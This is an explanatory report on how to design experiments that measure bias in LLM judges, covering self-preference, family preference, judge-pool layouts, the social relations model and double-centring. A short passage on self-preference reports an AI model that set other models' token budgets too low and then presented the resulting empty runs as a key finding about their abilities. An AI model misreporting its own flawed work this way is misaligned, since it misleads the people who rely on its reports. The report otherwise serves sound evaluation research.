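# Experimental designs for measuring bias in LLM-as-judge evaluation

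## What is an LLM judge, and what counts as bias in one?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that grades text, usually an answer that another language model wrote. The judge receives the question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, which is a score, a choice between two answers, or a label such as "safe". A model whose answers a judge grades is called an evaluatee. One model can be both judge and evaluatee, and can even grade its own answers.

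Developers turned to LLM judges because human graders are expensive and slow, and the older automatic measures are crude. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), those measures mostly count how many words a text shares with a reference text, which is a poor guide to the quality of a story or a piece of advice. Language models looked like a workable alternative once their judgments began to agree with people's. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human in 85% of first-round votes, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. The figures drop to 66% and 63% when ties are included.

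LLM judges are now used to produce leaderboards, train models and test safety. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a leaderboard built on 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between anonymous chatbots. The judge, GPT-4, compares each evaluated model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4. *FairJudge* (2026) lists training and evaluation as the two main uses of judges. In training, the developer has a judge mark which answers are preferable and then trains a model to produce more like them. In safety tests, a judge may read a model's reply to a dangerous request and record whether the model refused. Zheng and colleagues (2023) largely left safety aside, though they expected that a modified prompt would be enough to cover it.

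The damage from a biased judge depends on what the judge is used for. An incorrect leaderboard ranking can be recomputed. A model trained on the verdicts of a judge that favors long answers learns to write long answers. In a safety test, a biased judge may pass a model that should fail.

### What goes in and what comes out

In pointwise judging, the judge rates one answer at a time. The prompt might contain the question "Why does ice float?", the answer "Because ice is less dense than liquid water", and an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and helpfulness. The judge returns a score, such as 7, and perhaps a sentence of explanation.

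In pairwise judging, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one. The prompt now contains the same question, the answer about density as Answer A, "Because ice is colder than water" as Answer B, and an instruction to name the better answer or declare a tie. The judge returns "A".

Pairwise judging scales poorly, since ten evaluatees make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Pointwise judging scales better, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. Pointwise scores can also be turned into pairwise verdicts. *JudgeBench* (2024) does this with reward models (models that score answers for use in training), counting the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.

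In this report, an LLM judge is a language model together with its prompt, its rubric (the list of grading criteria) and its settings. The prompt alone can change how well the same model grades. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, but in 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand without seeing the two answers. A finding about "GPT-4 as a judge" is therefore about one particular combination of model, prompt, rubric and settings.

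### Bias and its look-alikes

Bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something that should not matter. Suppose someone adds an invented book reference to Answer B about ice. The reference doesn't make the answer more correct, so if it leads judges to choose that answer more often, it has biased them.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a testing framework on this idea. They take a prompt and record the judge's verdict, *y*. Then they have another language model change one thing that ought to be irrelevant, such as the length of an answer or its citations, and record the new verdict, *ŷ*. They treat any difference between the two as a sign of bias. For a single prompt that is too quick, because many judges will sometimes change their verdict on an identical prompt. What identifies a bias is a difference that survives averaging:

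bias = average of (*ŷ* − *y*) over many items

In pairwise judging, *y* can be 1 when the answer in question wins and 0 when it loses, so the bias is a change in win rate.

Random inconsistency, or noise, is the part of a judge's error that averaging removes. Suppose two evaluatees give equally good answers, so a fair judge would score them the same on average, but the actual judge favours one by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. If the gap between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 3 points, the random error in the average gap is 3 divided by the square root of the number of questions.

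| Questions | Random error in the average gap | Where the average gap will usually fall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

The correct gap is zero in every row. A study with 25 questions is too small to distinguish the judge's favouritism from chance. A study with 10,000 will give a precise but false estimate that one evaluatee is better by about 0.3 of a point, so adding data makes the wrong answer look more certain.

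Plain inaccuracy is also different from bias. Zheng and colleagues describe a word problem about a bookshop where the correct total is $280. GPT-4 had to judge two answers, $115 and $295. It chose $295, and in its explanation added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295. When given the question by itself, it got 280. Nothing suggests that who wrote the answer or how it looked affected the verdict. Ye and colleagues include "fallacy oversight", which means ignoring faulty reasoning when the final result is right, among their 12 types of bias. Under the definition used here, it is an inaccuracy unless the judge overlooks the faults of some evaluatees more than those of others.

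Leniency is how high a judge scores on average, regardless of who wrote the answer. One judge may average 8 and another 6 on the same answers. If both score every evaluatee, the ranking need not change. Leniency does matter when there is a fixed pass mark, as in some safety tests. It also matters when different judges score different evaluatees, because a model scored by a lenient judge will look better than it is.

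Deciding what "should not matter" is itself a judgement. In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to consider the answers' "level of detail" but ignore their length. Detail usually takes words, so a preference for longer answers partly follows from these instructions. Researchers therefore have to state how much credit the extra words deserved before they can claim a length bias.

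### The usual suspects

Most of the research concerns five suspected causes. Zheng and colleagues examined three of them together in 2023, when they knew of no systematic study of LLM judges.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The 2023 test used pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so for only 23.8%, and for most of the rest it chose whichever answer came first. The pairs were hard to judge, since even people sometimes could not tell the two answers apart.

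Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their extra content justifies. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 pad each list with reworded copies of the items already in it. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

Style bias occurs when tone, formatting or other surface features affect the judge's verdict. For instance, Ye and colleagues test whether rewriting a correct answer in a gloomy tone changes the verdict.

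A judge shows self-preference when it favors its own answers over equally good answers by others. The 2023 paper calls this "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology, and some later work uses that name.

Family preference is a judge's tendency to overrate answers from other models that share its developer or lineage. This bias would lower the score of every outside model on the 500-prompt leaderboard described above, where GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of another version of GPT-4.

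### When a judge prefers its own answers

Self-preference is much harder to establish than position bias. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the judges they tested had it. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The data were also limited and the differences small.

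A judge that scores its own answers higher than others may be biased, or its answers may be better. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models in the 2023 study, so a perfectly fair judge would have ranked it first, just as GPT-4 would. A judge's high score for its own answer is evidence of bias only if it would have given a lower score to an equally good answer from another source. Anyone claiming bias must therefore say what the score would have been without the suspected cause. The 2023 study used human votes for this comparison.

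Researchers can test for position bias by showing the judge the same two answers in the opposite order, which changes nothing else. They can't change authorship alone in this way, because another model's answer will have its own length, tone and mistakes. Zheng and colleagues considered rewriting answers in another model's style but found that this could not easily be done without also changing the answers' quality.

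This is where confounds come in. A confound is something that varies together with the suspected cause and could produce the same result. Say a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and a rival's answers an average of 7. If its own answers are also twice as long, length is a confound, because a judge that likes long answers and has no idea who wrote them would produce the same one-point gap. Quality is a confound too, and a more stubborn one, since it is present whenever the judge is a better or worse writer than the models it grades. Human votes help with quality but leave length where it was: if people care less about length than the judge does, the judge will still rate itself above the human figure, with no favouritism towards itself as such. (None of this arises unless the judge also appears among the evaluatees, which is a choice that the designer of the study makes.)

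Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Even the strongest current models produce work that a fair judge should mark down. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model that gave its own attempts at these tasks a passing grade would be wrong, but not necessarily biased.

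*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from an earlier round of the same project that shows how this could happen. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their token budget (the amount of text they may produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge built on GPT-6 Astra might well miss the flaw for the same reason GPT-6 Astra did, and would then overrate the report no matter who wrote it.

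## Should judges and evaluated models come from the same pool?

In a shared-pool design, the same models serve as judges and evaluated models, so a judge can score its own answers. A fixed-pool design rules this out because no model fills both roles. The choice limits which biases a study can detect, since more questions or better statistics cannot make up for untested combinations of judge and evaluated model.

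### Five layouts

In the tables below, each row is a judge and each column is an evaluated model. A tick represents all of the judge's scores for that model's answers. "Self" marks a judge scoring its own answers, and a dash marks a combination the study leaves out.

The simplest layout has one judge and many evaluatees. The 500-prompt leaderboard with GPT-4 as its only judge has this form.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
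|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge X** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

With scores from only Judge X, we can't tell whether an evaluated model scores well because its answers are good or because Judge X favors them more than other judges would.

A fixed-pool design adds more judges, none of which is an evaluatee.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge X** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Judge Y** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
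| **Judge Z** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Y and Z now provide a comparison for X's opinion of A. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) tested six judges for nine biases and showed every judge the same answer pairs. The pairs and the before-and-after method came from Ye and colleagues.

In a full shared pool, every model judges every model, including itself.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
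|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | self | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Model B** | ✓ | self | ✓ |
| **Model C** | ✓ | ✓ | self |

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, has eleven models grade their own and one another's conversations, which makes an 11 × 11 table. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has eight models answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers.

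A researcher can also run a shared pool but skip the self-judging cells, for example to keep self-preference out of a ranking.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Model B** | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| **Model C** | ✓ | ✓ | – |

Excluding models' scores of their own answers does not remove family preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) let no model judge its own answers, but each of their four judges scored answers from its own family.

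Under partial overlap, some models appear on both lists and others on only one.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | self | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Judge X** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Judge Y** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, uses twelve judges, two of which (GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.3-70B) also score answers by their own model. Six judges unrelated to the models suspected of being favored serve as controls. Suppose a judge prefers its own model's answers 9 percentage points more often than human raters do, and the control judges prefer those answers 5 points more often than the humans do. The estimated self-preference is then 4 points. The subtraction removes biases the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

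### What goes into a score

The additive model is a way of splitting each score into parts:

score = overall mean + judge leniency + evaluatee standing + pair effect + error

Suppose the average of all scores in a study is 7.0. Judge X scores 0.5 above that on average, and evaluated model A receives 0.8 above it on average. From these averages alone, we would expect X to give A about 8.3. If X's actual average for A is 8.7, the pair effect is 0.4. If X gives one of A's answers 8.2, that score has an error of −0.5.

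In symbols, the score that judge *j* gives evaluatee *m* on question *q* is

*y*<sub>jmq</sub> = *μ* + *a*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>m</sub> + *g*<sub>jm</sub> + *e*<sub>jmq</sub>

where the leniencies *a* average zero over the judges, the standings *b* average zero over the evaluatees, and the pair effects *g* average zero along each row and each column. Without these conditions the split would be arbitrary, since one could add a point to every leniency and take a point off the mean. A fuller model has a term for how hard each question is. In a crossed design every cell covers the same questions, so their difficulty cannot favour one cell over another.

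Self-preference and family preference are both pair effects. Self-preference appears in the cells where a model judges itself, and family preference in the cells where the judge and evaluatee are different models from the same family. Both can be small compared with leniency. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, the average score a judge gives ranges from 0.404 to 0.720, so the choice of judge changes a score about as much as the choice of model does. All eleven self-judging cells still have a positive remainder after leniency and standing are subtracted.

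Standing measures the judges' average opinion, which may differ from quality. If every judge on the panel likes long answers, a long-winded evaluatee will have a high standing, and this bias can't be detected from the table. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, acknowledge the same limit in their model, where any bias that all the judges share becomes part of the evaluatee's score.

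A single score per cell also cannot separate the pair effect from the error. This is a practical problem because judges are noisy. When Casu and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 identical prompts twice in their position test, it changed its verdict on 116 of 438. Using many questions solves most of the problem because the noise averages out.

The layouts differ in which of these terms a researcher can estimate.

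| Layout | Leniency | Standing | Pair effects | Self-preference | Family preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | No | Only mixed with the judge's pair effects | No | No | No |
| Fixed pool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if some judges and evaluatees are relatives |
| Shared pool with self-judging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from one cell per model | Yes, if the pool contains relatives |
| Shared pool without self-judging | Yes, after a correction for the empty cells | Yes, after the same correction | Yes | No | Yes, if the pool contains relatives |
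| Partial overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for models on both lists | Yes, if some judges and evaluatees are relatives |

Measuring self-preference requires at least one model to serve as both judge and evaluated model, but an experiment can measure family preference without having any model judge itself. For example, one Claude model can judge another Claude model's answers while judges from other developers score the same answers. A shared pool with only one model per developer cannot separate the two biases. If the Claude model in that pool overrates its own answers, it might overrate answers from any Anthropic model, and the pool contains no second Claude model to test this.

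### Arguments for and against sharing

The main advantage of a fixed pool is that the answers stay the same while the judges vary, so any difference between two judges' scores must come from the judges. The researcher can also choose or construct answers to suit the question, such as pairs that differ only in length, and can test new judges later on the same answers. A shared pool seems to add little when studying judges' traits, such as leniency or sensitivity to order.

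A shared pool can hold the answers constant too, as long as each model writes its answers once and every judge receives the same copies. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) does this with three models that answer questions from supplied documents and then check all the answers for planted false claims. The study compares the three judges on the same answer. Comparing one judge's performance on its own answers with its performance on the others' would be misleading, because answers by Grok, one of the three models, are the hardest for every judge to check. Grok would look worse at judging itself for a reason unrelated to authorship. When judges are compared on the same answer, a judge catches planted errors in its own model's answers at nearly the same rate as the other two judges do (a difference of −0.5 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7).

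If judges and evaluated models come from the same pool, every model has a self-judging cell, in which it judges its own output. The number of these cells affects how small a self-preference the study can detect. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) uses four judges to compare summaries by four models, but only one model is on both lists, so only one of the 16 cells is self-judging. That cell is closer to the judges' consensus than almost any other. The large deviations are in other cells. Qwen3-235B scores 13.4 to 15.5 points above the consensus when GPT-4o-mini is the judge, but 10.2 to 14.7 points below it when GPT-OSS-120b is. The paper reports no self-preference but does not generalise from this, because with one self-judging model the study could have detected only an effect about as large as those disagreements.

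More questions would not have helped much, although they would have measured the one self-judging cell more precisely. Cells in that table differ by ten points or more for reasons unrelated to self-judging, and any of those reasons could make a single cell high or low. Adding more self-judging models does help. If self-judging made no difference and each self-judging cell were equally likely to be positive or negative, a single cell would be positive half the time, but all eleven would be positive in only about one in 2,000 studies. This is roughly why the eleven positive cells in *Composition, Not Conversation* are persuasive and a single one would not be.

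The drawback of a shared pool is that each added model changes both the set of judges and the set of evaluated models. Suppose ten judges average 7.0 and one of them averages 7.5, for a leniency of +0.5. An eleventh model joins and, as a judge, averages 4.8. The panel's mean falls to 6.8, so the same judge's leniency rises to +0.7 even though its scores haven't changed. If the new model also writes poor answers, they lower every judge's average. Awuni and colleagues left a fifth model, Falcon 40B, out of their main analysis because it called a tie in 88.5% of its verdicts as a judge and received very little support as an evaluated model.

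A shared pool also makes it hard to separate a model's skill at judging from its skill at answering. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gains the most from grading itself, 12.9 points against an average of 2.6. Weak models may favour themselves more, or they may miss the same mistakes when grading that they make when answering. Or the strong models may have had less room to overrate themselves because their scores were already near the top of the scale. This last problem can be severe. In *Play Favorites* (2025), another study with a judge-by-model table, most scores fall between 0.90 and 1.0. A fixed pool lets the researcher vary judging skill separately from answer quality, by pairing weak judges with strong answers and strong judges with weak ones, but it can't show how a judge grades its own answers.

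Partial overlap between the two pools is often a sensible compromise for a study of one particular judge. Researchers can add as many control judges as the budget allows without changing the answers being judged. But a study in which only one or two models judge their own answers provides little evidence about models in general.

### The social relations model

Psychologists faced the same design problem when they asked members of a group to rate one another. Their standard method is the social relations model, which Kenny (2021) dates to his work with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s. It splits one person's rating of another into a perceiver effect, a target effect and a relationship effect. In *The Social Relations Model*, Back and Kenny (2010) give the example of Alan, who thinks Debby is very intelligent. Alan may think that of most people (perceiver effect), most people may think it of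 Debby (target effect), or Alan may rate Debby higher than either tendency would predict (relationship effect).

These three effects are leniency, standing and the pair effect under other names. Back and Kenny use the word "leniency" for the perceiver effect in ratings of liking. A shared pool without self-judging is a round-robin design, in which everyone rates everyone else. A block design splits people into two groups, and each person rates only members of the other group, as in speed dating between men and women. A fixed pool is half of a block design, because the judges score the evaluatees but the evaluatees never score the judges. *The Social-Relations Model for Asymmetric-Block-Design Data* is a tutorial on fitting such data in the statistical language R.

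One useful thing to borrow is the correction for empty cells. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, print a small example of four people rating one another. Here it is with the averages added:

| Perceiver | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
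| **Person 1** | – | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 |
| **Person 2** | 2 | – | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| **Person 3** | 3 | 3 | – | 1 | 2.33 |
| **Person 4** | 1 | 4 | 3 | – | 2.67 |
| **Average received** | 2.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.58 |

Person 1 gives an average rating of 3.00, and the average of all twelve ratings is 2.58, so Person 1 seems to be lenient by 0.42. But Person 1 receives low ratings (2.00 on average) and doesn't have to rate Person 1. The three people left to rate are a better-than-average group, which raises Person 1's average. Hayashi, Kimura and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Role of Big Five Personality Traits in Audio-Visual Rapport Estimation*, give the formula that allows for this in a group of *n* people:

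leniency = [(*n* − 1)² / *n*(*n* − 2)] × average given + [(*n* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 2)] × average received − [(*n* − 1) / (*n* − 2)] × overall average

For Person 1, this is 1.125 × 3.00 + 0.375 × 2.00 − 1.5 × 2.58, or 0.25. In a pool of language models, the same distortion makes the best model look harsher than it is, because it never scores its own answers, which are the best in the pool. If its standing is 1.8 points above the average of ten models, the other nine average 0.2 below that average, and the mean score it gives as a judge is 0.2 too low.

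Psychologists also collect self-ratings separately and compare them with the round-robin ratings. In *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias*, Kwan, John and colleagues (2008) contrast two older approaches with one based on the model's components. The first compares people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of others, so a person who really is better than the others will look conceited. The second compares people's self-ratings with the ratings others give them, so anyone who rates everybody highly will look conceited. Kenny recommends subtracting the perceiver effect and the target effect from the self-rating. For a language model, this means subtracting its leniency as a judge and its standing with other judges from the score it gives itself.

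Kwan and colleagues also found that the second approach becomes equivalent to the component-based one when people give rankings. Rankings can't reflect leniency, because every judge that ranks eight answers gives an average rank of 4.5. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* can therefore compare the rank a judge gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give that answer. On average, judges place their own answers 1.22 places closer to the top than the other judges do.

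A study of LLM judges could borrow two correlations from the social relations model. Generalised reciprocity is the correlation between perceiver and target effects, which for language models would indicate whether lenient judges also write highly rated answers. Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tutorial*, a guide to software for the model, that this correlation can't be estimated when some people only judge and others only compete, so a study would need models in both roles. Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between the two relationship effects in a pair, which indicates whether B tends to rate A unusually highly when A does the same for B. Among people, this is typically positive for liking and near zero for judgements of character traits, according to Back and Kenny. Language models that grade anonymous answers can't return a favour, so a positive correlation among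 them would more likely come from a shared style or shared training and could be a sign of family preference.

Estimates of these correlations are unlikely to be precise, however, because a typical study has one pool of five to eleven models. Psychologists usually collect data from many small groups, and even those can be too few. Nestler and colleagues had trouble in simulations of an extended version of the model when they used only a few small groups, such as 15 groups of five. LLM judges can score hundreds of answers by the same evaluatee without tiring as human raters would. This makes the estimate of each pair effect precise, but a correlation across ten models still has only ten data points.

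### What each layout costs

In a full shared pool of ten models with 200 prompts and pointwise scoring, each model judges all ten answers to each prompt, so the study needs 10 × 10 × 200 = 20,000 judge calls. With pairwise scoring, the ten models form 45 pairs, and each judge compares every pair in both orders to balance position. That takes 10 × 45 × 2 × 200 = 180,000 calls, each with two answers to read.

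| Layout (10 evaluatees, 200 prompts) | Pointwise calls | Pairwise calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Fixed pool with three judges | 6,000 | 54,000 |
| Shared pool without self-judging | 18,000 | 144,000 |
| Shared pool with self-judging | 20,000 | 180,000 |

The gap widens as the pool grows. With 20 models in a full shared pool, pointwise scoring takes 80,000 calls and pairwise scoring takes 1.52 million. Extending a study also takes more calls with a shared pool. An eleventh model adds 4,200 pointwise calls, because it has to judge every model and be judged by every other model, while a fourth judge in the fixed pool adds 2,000.

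Researchers who need pairwise verdicts can avoid most of the calls by comparing every answer with one baseline answer per prompt instead of with every other answer. For the ten-model pool, this takes 40,000 calls. The baseline should come from a model outside the pool's families, because otherwise some judges will compare other families' answers with one from their own.

Zhu and colleagues used five models as both judges and evaluatees, and say they stopped at five because of the cost of full crossing. They propose rotating the judges, so that each answer gets one judge and every judge scores an equal share of each evaluatee's answers. For ten models and 200 prompts, this needs only 2,000 pointwise calls. Rotation suits a leaderboard because differences in the judges' average leniency cancel out. It is a poor choice for measuring self-preference, because each judge-evaluatee pair has 20 scores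 instead of the 200 from full crossing, which makes the random error in its average about three times as large, and the judges of a given model no longer score the same answers.

### Adding common answers to a shared pool

Many of the drawbacks of a shared pool come from having no fixed reference outside it. A mixed design adds one by having every judge also evaluate a set of anchor answers. These are written by people or by models unrelated to any in the pool, and they stay the same when the pool changes.

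| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Anchor set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | self | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Model B** | ✓ | self | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Model C** | ✓ | ✓ | self | ✓ |

The researcher can calculate each judge's leniency from the anchors alone, so adding a model that gives strange scores or writes bad answers no longer shifts the other judges' leniency estimates. If the anchors have reliable quality scores, the researcher can also use them to measure judging skill separately from how well the judge writes, and then test whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B overrates itself more than other models that judge equally badly.

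Two anchor answers for each of 100 prompts give ten judges 200 more answers to score. This adds 2,000 calls to the original 20,000, or 10%. Paying people to grade the 200 answers may well cost more than those calls.

The anchors should answer the same kinds of prompts as the pool does, because a judge's leniency can depend on the subject. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was their most lenient judge on general conversation and one of the harshest on mental-health support. The anchors should also be scored in the same format as the pool. Casu and colleagues come close to a mixed design. They used fixed answer pairs to test the nine biases and a shared pool of six models, which produced 5,400 scores, to study self-preference. But the judges gave pairwise verdicts on the fixed pairs and scores from 1 to 10 in the shared pool, so the fixed pairs cannot be used to calibrate leniency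 in the pool's scores.

For a researcher choosing among these layouts, the question should come first:

| Research question | Suitable layout |
|---|---|
| Which of these models gives the best answers? | Fixed pool, with several judges unrelated to the evaluatees |
| Do order, length or false citations sway a judge? | Fixed pool, with answers constructed for the test |
| Do judges favour models from their own developer? | Fixed pool with overlapping families, plus unrelated judges |
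| Does one particular judge favour itself? | Partial overlap with unrelated control judges, which will reveal only a large effect |
| Do language models in general favour themselves? | Shared pool with self-judging and as many models as the budget allows |
| Does self-preference change with ability, or from one generation of models to the next? | Shared pool with anchor answers |

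## How can a table of scores separate favouritism from quality?

In a full shared pool, the self-judging cells form the diagonal of the table. *Play Favorites* includes such a table, in which Claude-v2 and GPT-3.5-turbo appear to score their own answers higher, and notes that there is no clear criterion for when this pattern amounts to bias. The additive model supplies a criterion because only one part of a score, the pair effect, can be favouritism. A good measure therefore has to remove the other parts from the self-judging cell.

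### Rows, columns and both

Suppose *n* models have judged one another on so many questions that random error has averaged out. The score model *f* gives its own answers is then

*y*<sub>ff</sub> = *μ* + *a*<sub>f</sub> + *b*<sub>f</sub> + *g*<sub>ff</sub>

where *a* is leniency, *b* is standing and *g* is the pair effect.

The obvious comparison is with the scores the same judge gives everyone else, which fill the rest of its row. The overall mean and the judge's leniency are in every cell of that row, so they cancel. Standings and pair effects don't. Both sum to zero along the row, so if model *f* has a total of *b*<sub>f</sub> + *g*<sub>ff</sub>, the other *n* − 1 models share the same amount with the opposite sign. Subtracting their average gives

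row contrast = [*n* / (*n* − 1)] × (*b*<sub>f</sub> + *g*<sub>ff</sub>)

The usual way of measuring self-preference compares the win rate a judge gives itself with the win rates it gives others. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) objects that this comparison still includes the standing *b*<sub>f</sub>, so a judge seems to favour itself more when its answers are better. The win rates in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* show how much this can mislead. Claude Opus 5 ranks its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, and Qwen 3.5 122B does so for only 30.2%. But the panel as a whole also puts Opus first by a wide margin and Qwen next to last. Opus ranks its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges do, and Qwen ranks its own 0.73 places higher, so the two models favour themselves by similar amounts.

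That last comparison runs down a column of the table. The answers are the same for every judge, so their quality cancels, but now the judge's leniency stays in:

column contrast = [*n* / (*n* − 1)] × (*a*<sub>f</sub> + *g*<sub>ff</sub>)

Judges can differ widely in leniency. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges marked 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and the most generous judge differed by 219 points on average, even though all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56).

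Subtracting both averages, as Kenny recommends for people's self-ratings, removes both problems. This is called double-centring:

*y*<sub>ff</sub> − row mean − column mean + overall mean = *g*<sub>ff</sub>

Subtracting both averages removes the overall mean twice, so double-centring adds it back once. *Composition, Not Conversation* used this method on its table of eleven models. The method slightly understates the bonus a judge gives its own answers, because the inflated score also raises the averages it is compared with. If all *n* models add the same bonus to their own answers, double-centring recovers (*n* − 1)/*n* of it, or 80% with five models and 91% with eleven.

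*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 178 scientific tasks, applies the same idea to a panel of three judges scoring nine models, two of which were also judges. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 out of 10 and the other eight models an average of 5.06, a gap of 2.84. The other two judges also scored Sol higher than the rest, but by only 2.02. The difference between the two gaps is Sol's self-preference, which is +0.83 when calculated from unrounded scores. For Grok 4.5, the other judge that was also scored, it is +0.11.

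Sol favours itself relative to how it scores other models, but a column contrast, which compares its score for itself with the other judges' scores for it, would suggest the opposite. Sol is the strictest judge on the panel. It scored the other eight models between 0.37 and 1.82 points lower than the other judges did, but scored its own work only 0.2 points below the 8.1 they gave it.

### When a column is enough

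A judge that has to choose between answers can't be lenient, because each pairwise comparison awards one point, either to the winner or split between the two. Every judge therefore awards the same total, all the leniencies are zero, and the column contrast leaves only the pair effect. This requires balanced data, with each judge comparing each pair equally often.

Rankings have the same property. The effect is visible in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where eight judges both scored and ranked the same answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. The most likely explanation is that Terra scores all answers harshly.

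### The four-family study

Awuni and colleagues' test of family preference with balanced pairwise data shows most clearly what goes wrong with the row contrast. They used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts, giving six pairs per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. They averaged the two orders, so if a judge chose a different answer after the swap, each answer got half a point.

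The table shows the share of available points that each family's answers received from their own family's judge and from the other three judges. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Family | From its own judge | From the other judges | Row contrast | Column contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
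| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The row contrast makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Across the four families, the row contrast has a correlation of 0.95 with ability, estimated from each family's wins and losses. The column contrast gives Qwen and Yi the same lift, and its correlation with ability is −0.24.

Both contrasts have the same average, 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), because the standings in a complete pool sum to zero. Either can therefore be used to test whether a panel favours its own families on average, but the row contrast is misleading when used to identify the most biased family.

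Awuni and colleagues checked whether differences in quality could explain the lifts. In a logistic regression, a judge from the same family raised an answer's odds of support by 31%. The increase was 35% after they added controls for ability, length, similarity of style, the prompt's category and the families involved. People also labelled 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. Adding the human verdict to the regression changed the coefficient for family from 0.370 to 0.382.

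These checks are weaker evidence than they look. All four judges read the same answers, so an answer's length, its author's ability and the human verdict on it are the same whether or not the judge is related to the author. The crossed design had already balanced these factors, so controlling for them again could hardly have removed the effect. (In a logistic regression, adding a balanced control that predicts the outcome tends to increase the other coefficients slightly, as happened here.) A control can explain the effect only if it varies with the judge as well as the answer. Similarity of style between judge and candidate varies in this way but predicted nothing. Much of the effect was accounted for by another such control, how predictable the text is to the judge.

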